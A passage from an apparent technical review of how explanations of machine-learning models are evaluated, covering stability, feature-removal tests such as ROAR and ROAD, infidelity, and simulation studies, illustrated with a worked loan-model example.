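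The evidence is weaker than it looks. The formula uses absolute distances, so a method whose numbers are always small will rank well on every network unless the tester rescales the maps first. The researchers also set δ high, at 5.0 in their example images. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a change of 5 in the raw score changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150, so the model may treat such images differently. Even a small δ would not solve the problem of max(x₁, x₂), where the outputs are equal but the correct gradients are opposite.

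Internal activity can be more informative in that case. A network can compute the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Between the two points in the example, the ReLU unit falls by 100%, from 0.01 to 0, while the output does not change. The representation-based version of relative stability would therefore treat the gradient's switch as a response to a real change in the model, but the output-based version would treat it as extreme instability.

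Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Yeh and colleagues compared each method with its own smoothed version. Kiourti and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and scored them all by resetting pixels to a reference value. When the reference value is black, this scoring favours the methods that multiply by the input, because they give a score of zero to black pixels, which resetting leaves unchanged.

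Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for a bug needs to see that the model reacts to background noise, even if the explanation then varies from one image to the next. A scientist studying the phenomenon being modelled may prefer an explanation that leaves out the noise and is more stable than the model.

### Guarantees

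Measuring stability on a sample of slightly changed inputs can miss the one that changes the explanation most, so some researchers have looked for guarantees. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a guarantee that no change to the image within a certified distance will alter the certified explanation map.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" in another sense in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They blank out every feature that an explanation doesn't select, then test whether the model's prediction stays the same when some of those features are restored. In one example, the patches that LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

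Earlier work required the prediction to stay the same under every possible addition of up to r features, which is usually impossible to check. Jin and colleagues instead estimate the stability rate, the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In the loan model, a missed payment alone leads to a denial, and no addition reverses it, so its stability rate is 1. High debt alone leads to an approval, but adding the missed payment, the collections notice or both changes it to a denial. The approval stays in only one of the four cases, when nothing is added, so the stability rate of high debt for r = 2 is 0.25.

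For larger models they test N random additions. To be within e of the true rate with probability at least 1 − p, it is enough that

N ≥ ln(2/p) / (2e²)

With e and p both 0.05, this comes to 738 additions, regardless of the model's size or the number of features. The guarantee covers the average over additions, so rare, damaging additions can still exist. The earlier method covered every addition, but only for a smoothed version of the model that averages predictions over randomly blanked inputs. If that version keeps a quarter of the features each time, the guarantee extends to at most two added features, and accuracy falls.

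Jin and colleagues selected the top 25% of features in 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, and all of them beat a random selection. On tweets, the methods differed little. LIME was among the most stable methods here, although it was the least stable in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's MNIST experiment. The two results are compatible because LIME may select different patches in each copy of an image, while each selection is enough to keep the prediction from changing when features are added. This measure also has a trivial case, since an explanation that selects every feature leaves none to add and so has a perfect rate.

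### The model's uncertainty as a warning sign

Computing any of these scores requires producing many explanations. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) looked for a warning of unstable explanations that needs less computation, using the model's uncertainty. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and if the trees disagree about a case, the training data probably did not determine how to treat it. For a neural network, they measured the disagreement between repeated runs with random units switched off.

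They added noise to the inputs and compared how each explanation ranked the features before and after. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if every pair of features keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. They then discarded the half of the cases with the most uncertain predictions.

| Dataset | SHAP on random forest: all cases | SHAP: more certain half | LIME on neural network: all cases | LIME: more certain half |
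|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

The warning worked well for beans and rice but poorly for wine, where the labels are subjective quality ratings and the model is uncertain about most cases. If a τ of 0.7 or more counts as stable, 99.6% of the remaining bean explanations were stable, compared with 73.5% for wine.

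Mikriukov and colleagues concluded, partly from a feature-removal experiment, that explanations of uncertain predictions are also less faithful. They also added columns of random numbers to the data, retrained the models and found that SHAP gave these columns more of the credit when the prediction was uncertain. This second result does not show that the explanations were wrong, because a faithful explanation should credit the random columns if the model relied on them in those cases.

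They propose saving computation by not explaining the uncertain cases, but those are the cases in which a user has most reason to doubt the model. Their other suggestions, to use a more thorough method for these cases or to show the uncertainty beside the explanation, avoid that problem.

### Paraphrased text

Testers can't change text as slightly as they can change an image's brightness, so they replace words with synonyms. Sakib, Wang and colleagues did this to film reviews in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), replacing each word with a probability of 20%. Their "rationale" is a list of SHAP values, one for each word or part of a word. Their stability score for BERT, a language model trained here to classify reviews as positive or negative, fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 on one test set. The score fell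 in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and data split.

However, the score averages the cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different reviews that share a label, rather than comparing each review with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews may praise different things in different words, so we should expect a low score even if every explanation is faithful and stable. The drop shows that explanations within a class became less alike after paraphrasing, but not how much the explanation of any one review changed. Sakib and colleagues also acknowledge that the score includes noise from SHAP itself, which they ran with only 100 model evaluations per review. A more direct test would compare the explanation of each review with that of its paraphrase, check that the model's prediction stayed the same, and subtract the variation between repeated SHAP runs on the original review.

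## What happens when the features it names are removed?

Unlike stability tests, which compare explanations with one another, a removal test compares an explanation with what the model does. If a saliency map for "dog" highlights the animal's ears, covering the ears should lower the score for "dog" more than covering a patch of lawn does. The features removed can be pixels, words, entries on a form or steps in a language model's written reasoning.

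### Deleting features in order

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Delete the top feature, or the top few percent, by putting a neutral value in its place.
3. Run the model again and record its score for the original prediction.
4. Delete the next features, repeat until none are left, and plot the score against the share of features deleted.

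Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, summarised the plot by the area under the curve. A good explanation makes the score drop early, so a small area is better. They also ran the procedure in reverse, starting from a blurred image and restoring the most important pixels first, in which case a large area is better. The area is roughly the average height of the curve:

deletion = 1/(n + 1) × Σ over k = 0 to n of f(x without its top k features)

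insertion = 1/(n + 1) × Σ over k = 0 to n of f(only the top k features of x)

Here, f is the model's score for the original prediction and n is the number of features. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), studies typically go through every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

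In the loan model, deleting a feature means setting it to 0. The applicant with all three marks scores 0.9. Deleting only the missed payment (M) or only the collections notice (C) leaves the score unchanged, because the other keeps max(M, C) at 1. Deleting only high debt (D) lowers the score to 0.6, which is still a denial. Deleting M and C together lowers it to 0.4, and the applicant gets the loan. A tester who deletes one feature at a time would conclude that only high debt matters, and would miss the pair whose deletion reverses the decision. Trying every combination would reveal the pair, but a text of 50 words has more than a quadrillion combinations of words to delete.

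Deleting features cumulatively does reach some combinations. Because M and C are interchangeable, three rows cover all six possible orders:

| Order | Score as features go | Deletion (lower is better) | Score as features return | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, C | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.575 |
| M, C, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.550 |
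| M, D, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.625 |

The order that starts with high debt has the best deletion score, even though the model would still refuse the applicant if high debt were removed. The order M, D, C has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, because adding one of the two redundant marks immediately raises the model's score, but deleting only one of them doesn't change it.

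### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

A rationale has no ranking, so DeYoung and colleagues used two single measurements for a rationale r:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model becomes less confident without it, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, meaning that the model stays nearly as confident when given only the rationale. In the loan model, the missed payment alone has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.3. The pair M and C scores 0.5 and 0.3, while M and D scores 0.3 and 0. The best two-feature rationale therefore depends on the measure.

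For explanations that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They included a random ranking as a control. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for the random ranking. Its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330 for the random ranking.

They also ranked words by attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes when the network combines the words. On articles about medical trials, the attention ranking agreed far better than LIME with the passages people had marked (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words with the most attention had almost no effect on the model (a comprehensiveness of −0.002), so the ranking was plausible but not faithful. However, the model was poor at this task, and even the best ranking, by gradient, had a comprehensiveness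 of only 0.046.

Feature attributions make a more exact claim, because their numbers imply how far the output should fall. Yeh and colleagues turned that into the infidelity measure mentioned in the previous section:

infidelity = average over I of [ I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

I is a change to the input, φ is the list of attributions, and I · φ is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. Every mark on the loan applicant's file has the value 1, so the implied fall is the sum of the deleted marks' attributions. The table compares SHAP with occlusion, which sets each feature's attribution to the effect of deleting that feature alone.

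| Deleted | Actual fall | Fall implied by SHAP | Fall implied by occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| M and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| M and D | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| C and D | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| M, C and D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Infidelity, single deletions only** | | **0.042** | **0** |
| **Infidelity, all seven deletions** | | **0.036** | **0.071** |

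Yeh and colleagues proved that the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. It is the gradient if the tester makes a tiny change to one feature, occlusion if the tester deletes one feature at a time, and SHAP if the tester deletes every combination of features, weighted in a particular way. A low infidelity therefore shows that an explanation fits the changes the tester chose. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggested deleting square patches, since the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel contained.

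### An unfamiliar input can lower the score

A photograph has no natural "off" value for a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues considered black, grey and blurred replacements and warned that each can create false evidence. For example, if the first region restored to a grey canvas happens to be oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They chose blur for insertion because it avoids sharp edges, and a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can infer the content of small blurred patches from their surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one.

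The larger worry is that an image full of grey holes is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may fall because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. But new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

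Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument incomplete. They pointed out that the result is unambiguous for one particular trained model, because someone replaced the features and the prediction changed. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model. Their own objection is that the model's response to these inputs depends on more than the training data. Suppose a language model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester removes the word by substituting a marker for hidden text. Every explanation then relies on the model's output for the marker alone. The training data contained no such input, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and the settings of the training run. Readers expect an explanation to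 tell them what the model learned from data, but this one partly reflects those weights and settings.

Which objection matters depends on what the test is meant to find out. An engineer can use the raw test to learn how a camera system copes with a dirty lens, because the system will encounter blocked pixels in use. The raw test is not suitable for learning how the model uses a dog's ears in a normal photograph.

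Hase and colleagues found signs that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores. They tried random sets of words, limited to about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, and kept the set with the best score. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it found sets of words that made ordinary models slightly more confident than the full text did, with an average sufficiency of −1.54 percentage points. For models that had seen texts with missing words during training, the average was 15.38 points, meaning they were less confident than with the full text. The researchers concluded that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence to one extreme. Part of the gap may instead arise because the two kinds of model use words differently.

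A method can also raise its score by optimizing for the test. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) describes a recent image method, DiffIG, that steers its calculation with a reward trained on its own insertion and deletion measure. In its developers' experiments, DiffIG kept 96–99% of its best score with the steering switched off. The paper also compares elaborate versions of integrated gradients, which use an image generator to choose the reference picture and the path from it, with a simple version that starts from random noise and follows a straight line. The simple version matched or beat the elaborate ones on all six combinations of dataset and classifier.

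Tables of data have the same problem. Suppose every applicant in a lender's records has either both a missed payment and a collections notice or neither. An applicant with the notice but no missed payment is then out of distribution, though nothing on the form looks odd. As described earlier, an absent feature can mean a fixed reference value or an average over people who share this applicant's remaining features. Sarpong and Commey list a third meaning, an average over other people's values regardless of what is on this applicant's form. The two kinds of average give different SHAP values unless the features are independent. Averaging only over people who share the remaining features avoids impossible applicants, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If the model uses only the missed payment, the notice still receives credit because we can infer from it that a payment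 was missed.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the model, in a test they called ROAR (remove and retrain). They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For each explanation method, they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If the method had found the informative pixels, these networks should do badly.

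The controls were removing pixels at random and removing pixels chosen by an edge detector. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better, but two of its variants did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the map of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their average.

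*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later found a similar result for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on the small CIFAR-10 images. Networks retrained without the pixels these methods ranked highest kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed.

Retraining makes grey patches familiar to the model, but it changes what the test measures. In the lender example, the records always pair a missed payment with a notice. If the lender's model uses only the missed payment, a faithful explanation names the missed payment. But if that column is deleted and the model is retrained, it learns to use the notice instead and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that this can happen because the retrained model is a different model, and because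 accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features has been removed. They hoped that testing several levels of removal would reveal such sets through a sudden drop in accuracy.

The ROAR paper's own demonstration can be read as evidence against its case for retraining. It used data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell as soon as the uninformative features were deleted, which made the wrong ranking seem right. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and deletion reached the informative ones. But all 16 features shared a source of noise. A linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it, and if this one did, deleting them damaged its calculation. ROAR measures how much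 a new model can learn about the label from the remaining features, whereas the original question was what the old model used.

The retrained networks may also learn from the position of the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the test blanks it out. A retrained network can then tell which side the object was on from the position of the blank. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

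They expressed this in terms of mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Let y be the class, R the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the image after the gaps are full. Then

I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | R) + I(R; y) − I(R; y | x′)

The left side governs how accurate a retrained network can be. The tester wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the pattern is known. The second term is the information the pattern itself gives about the class. The third cancels the second if the pattern is hard to recognise in the image. When every gap has the same reserved colour, the pattern is obvious, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

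### Less revealing replacements

Rong and colleagues therefore filled the gaps with noisy combinations of the neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern much harder to see. They called the test ROAD (remove and debias). With the leak reduced, skipping the retraining changed the results little and cut the computation by up to 99%. The correction also made the ranking of methods far more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

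Consistent rankings can still share the same error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. A likely reason is that a blurry map removes a whole region, while a finely speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels from which the network, or the filling procedure, can reconstruct the missing ones. The CIFAR-10 experiment fits this explanation, because smoothing one method's maps added no information about the model but brought its ROAR result level with that of Grad-CAM, whose maps are naturally coarse. The bias may also explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

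Realistic replacements are not always better in text. Hase and colleagues deleted random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models kept. Accuracy fell least when they hid the words from the model's attention or replaced them with the marker for hidden text. Replacing words with vectors of zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the marker. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. They used accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the input was, but a fluent substitute can also mislead the model by changing the meaning, as when "dull" fills the gap in "a ___ film".

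### Models trained to tolerate removal

A more direct remedy is to include incomplete inputs in training, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. The resulting models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy over six datasets. On texts with missing words, they were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models, and it hardly mattered any more what replaced the missing words. However, these explanations apply only to models trained this way. A bank that already uses an ordinary model must replace it or accept a test of a different model. The researchers also could not guarantee that this training removed the influence of the random starting weights.

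Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, accept the substitute. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the whole, and use the copy only for testing. Unlike ROAR, this needs one round of training for all explanation methods, and the random gaps reveal nothing about any of them. The test then deletes a random selection from the s features that the explanation names. The number deleted is at most

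min(α × s, β × n)

where α is a share the tester chooses. The second limit keeps the gaps no larger than those the copy met in training. The score is the fall in the share of correct answers.

Zheng and colleagues checked their measure by adding increasing amounts of random error to explanation methods, so that they knew the correct ranking. On images, text and time series, their measure recovered that ranking better than earlier ones. The older deletion measure sometimes gave completely random explanations better scores than ones that matched the known answer. This check shows that their measure can detect added random error, but not that it can rank two different methods correctly.

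Deleting only part of an explanation also brings back the redundancy problem. Suppose an explanation of the loan denial names M and C, and α is 0.5, so the test deletes one of them. Unless fine-tuning has changed how the copy uses the marks, the other keeps the risk at 0.9 and the explanation scores zero, even though deleting both would have reversed the decision.

Many language models already learn by filling in hidden words, which can help here. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) extends this masking to fine-tuning, when a model learns its particular task. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), of the company Guide Labs, build it into training from the beginning. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore texts in which anything from none to all of the words are hidden, so a missing word is an ordinary input. They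 report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

They require two things of a faithful attribution. Validity means that the model's training covered the kind of change that the test makes. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of the change to within a tolerance ξ:

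|actual change in output − change implied by the attribution| ≤ ξ

Hiding words is a valid test for Steerling-8B, which saw hidden words in training, but not for a model that never did. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the change in output when that word alone is hidden. This attribution automatically agrees with the test for single words, because it is the test's result, but it may not agree for groups of words. In the loan model, the same definition gives M and C zero each, which implies that deleting both does nothing, but the output actually falls by 0.5. Even when a model is trained with masking, the tester must therefore still remove features together.

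### Changing features inside a language model

Researchers can also remove a model's internal features, for example by using a sparse autoencoder to find units in one of the model's layers and then switching them off, or they can boost those units instead. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) asked whether SHAP can identify the units that affect a language model's output. They used sentences from film reviews and 32,768 units at the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model.

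The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from GPT-2's units whether a review is positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe rather than GPT-2 itself. They then increased the activity of one GPT-2 unit at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For 116 units, they compared these changes with the SHAP values, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

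SHAP values weakly indicated how much a unit mattered, but not whether it pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". The size of a unit's SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of its effect. With signs included to show direction, the correlation was −0.054, no better than chance. A more flexible probe gave similar correlations (0.279 and −0.157), and the second was again not statistically significant.

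The failure on direction owes something to the averaging. For a linear probe, a unit's average SHAP value is

probe weight × (average activity in the test sentences − average activity in the background sentences)

Both groups of sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The probe's weights on their own kept their signs and had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. This result is therefore evidence against using averaged SHAP values to predict direction, but much weaker evidence against using SHAP for a single sentence.

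Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested single sentences by deleting units (setting their activity to zero). Over 100 sentences, each sentence's own SHAP values had a correlation of 0.414 with the size of the effects. Much of this correlation came from separating active units from inactive ones, whose deletion changes nothing because they are already at zero. Among active units, the correlation fell to 0.202. The correlation for the direction of the effects was 0.144, which is weak but better than the −0.311 for the averaged values.

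They also tested SHAP on edits where the right answer was known. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a unit whose activity had changed above one whose activity had not 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52%, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that deleting a word spreads the change over many units, leaving each unit's change too small to detect. If so, removing any one of those units could have no visible effect even though together they carry the sentiment, just as removing the missed payment alone leaves the loan applicant's score at 0.9.

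## Does it help a reader predict the model's answer to a changed input?

In a removal test, the tester chooses which features to delete and decides in advance how the output should respond. A simulation test is more open-ended. A person or a second model reads the explanation, then predicts the original model's output for an input without having seen that output. This is closer to how people use explanations, because an applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan usually wants to know what would happen if the application were different.

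The test has two versions. In forward simulation, readers study some examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

### Four controls

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found faults in earlier simulation tests and added four controls:

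1. **Separate test items.** A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so a reader who has to predict that same output can copy it. Three earlier studies had explained and tested the same items. Hase and Bansal never explained the output that the reader had to predict.
2. **A no-explanation baseline.** Readers first made their predictions from the same examples without explanations.
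3. **Balance between right and wrong outputs.** The models were right more than 80% of the time, so a reader who ignored the model and gave the true answer would usually have matched it. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which reduces that strategy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the changed inputs kept their original prediction.
4. **Forced answers.** If readers may skip items, a method whose explanations apply to very few inputs can look excellent. Here they had to answer every item.

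The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and census records by whether the person earned more than $50,000. The readers were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses.

Each reader used one of five methods. LIME gave weights to words or to entries in the record. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word makes the same prediction very likely. The prototype method used a network that classifies an input by its similarity to known examples, and showed the most similar one. The decision boundary method listed small edits that together reverse the prediction. The composite combined all four. The table shows how many percentage points the readers' accuracy changed once they had the explanations. Its left and right halves group the same responses in two different ways.

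| Method | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would reach significance by chance, so even these two results need repeating. The margins of error were mostly around 9 or 10 points, so the other methods may have helped too little for the study to detect. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. The prototype method may have done better in the counterfactual test because readers had the explanation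 beside them, whereas in the forward test they had to remember 16 examples.

The readers also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings did not predict whether a reader would get the next answer right. On census records, the composite received the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and readers had to predict its response to a garbled version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The prediction became negative, but only 7 of 13 readers with explanations expected this. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" makes a positive prediction likely, which gives no guidance once the word is gone. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed. Hase and Bansal concluded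 that explanations need to distinguish what is sufficient for a prediction from what is necessary.

According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), an earlier study found that visual attributions did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures.

### Measuring the gain

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives a compact notation for the counterfactual version. If x is the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the changed input and e the explanation, the predictor P makes two predictions:

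ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The simulatability gain is the accuracy of the second prediction minus the accuracy of the first, averaged over many items. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. A value of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions less accurate. The normalised gain becomes erratic when accuracy without the explanation is close to 100%, because the gain is then divided by a very small number.

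In the loan model, an attribution can be correct and still mislead. The applicant with a missed payment (M), a collections notice (C) and high debt (D) scores 0.9, and the SHAP values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. Suppose four readers predict the decision after the applicant clears some of these problems. The first has no explanation and always expects another denial. The second assumes the debt caused the denial because it has the largest SHAP value, and expects approval whenever the debt is gone. The third subtracts the SHAP values of the cleared problems from 0.9 and compares the result with the threshold of 0.5. The fourth is given no numbers, only the sentence "The missed payment or the collections notice was enough on its own."

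| Marks cleared | Model | No explanation | Largest value | Subtraction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | deny (0.9) | deny | deny | deny (0.65) | deny |
| C | deny (0.9) | deny | deny | deny (0.65) | deny |
| D | deny (0.6) | deny | approve | deny (0.60) | deny |
| M and C | approve (0.4) | deny | deny | approve (0.40) | approve |
| M and D | deny (0.6) | deny | approve | approve (0.35) | deny |
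| C and D | deny (0.6) | deny | approve | approve (0.35) | deny |
| All three | approve (0.1) | deny | approve | approve (0.10) | approve |
| **Correct** | | **5 of 7** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 7** | **7 of 7** |
| **Normalised gain** | | | **−100%** | **0%** | **100%** |

The reader who follows the largest SHAP value does worst, and the one who does the arithmetic gains nothing overall, because SHAP splits the credit between two marks when either alone is enough to produce the model's answer. The scores also depend on which changed files the tester chooses. If the tester cleared only one mark at a time, the reader without an explanation would always be right, so no explanation could improve the score.

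### A limit on what SHAP values can tell a reader

The loan model is a single example, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit. Suppose a reader wants to know which of two things is true of a model, for instance whether its output rises or falls when the applicant's income rises slightly. The reader must decide from the attributions alone. Let s₀ be the reader's lowest chance of being right across all the models whose output rises, and s₁ the lowest chance across all those whose output falls. Then, under the theorem's conditions,

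s₀ + s₁ ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case no rule for reading the attributions beats guessing.

Three conditions must hold. First, the attribution method must be complete, meaning that the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the number it would get in a model of its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements. Second, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the reference inputs must include values outside the range the reader is asking about. Third, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

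A model with one input, x, shows why the theorem holds. The reference is x = 0 and the applicant is x = 1. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the reference and 1 for the applicant, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. A third model could match A near the applicant and output 1 at the reference. Its attribution would be zero, even though a small increase in x would still raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant, because the attribution also depends on what the model does far from the applicant.

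The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not mean that SHAP misleads on every model. A reader who knows more about the model may do better. If the model is linear, for example, SHAP describes it exactly. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes, or the loan model, whose features take only two values.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to find out whether failures are common in practice. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature affected the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, which fits Hase and Bansal's result for LIME on census records. On images, every method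 was close to guessing. However, the image test changed one pixel at a time, and users more often ask about a whole object or region.

Their alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and the reader wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. They estimate that testing ten features changing together would take roughly 20,000 runs. A developer can do this, but a loan applicant usually cannot run the lender's model.

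An explanation can also give one number to a group of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the loan model, a joint value of 0.5 for M and C would let the applicant correctly predict the effect of clearing both, but wouldn't show that clearing only one achieves nothing.

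### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Unlike a list of numbers, a self-explanation can express an "either … or" condition. Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-explanations help predict a model's answers, using 18 language models released in 2025. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answers to changed descriptions, with and without the explanation.

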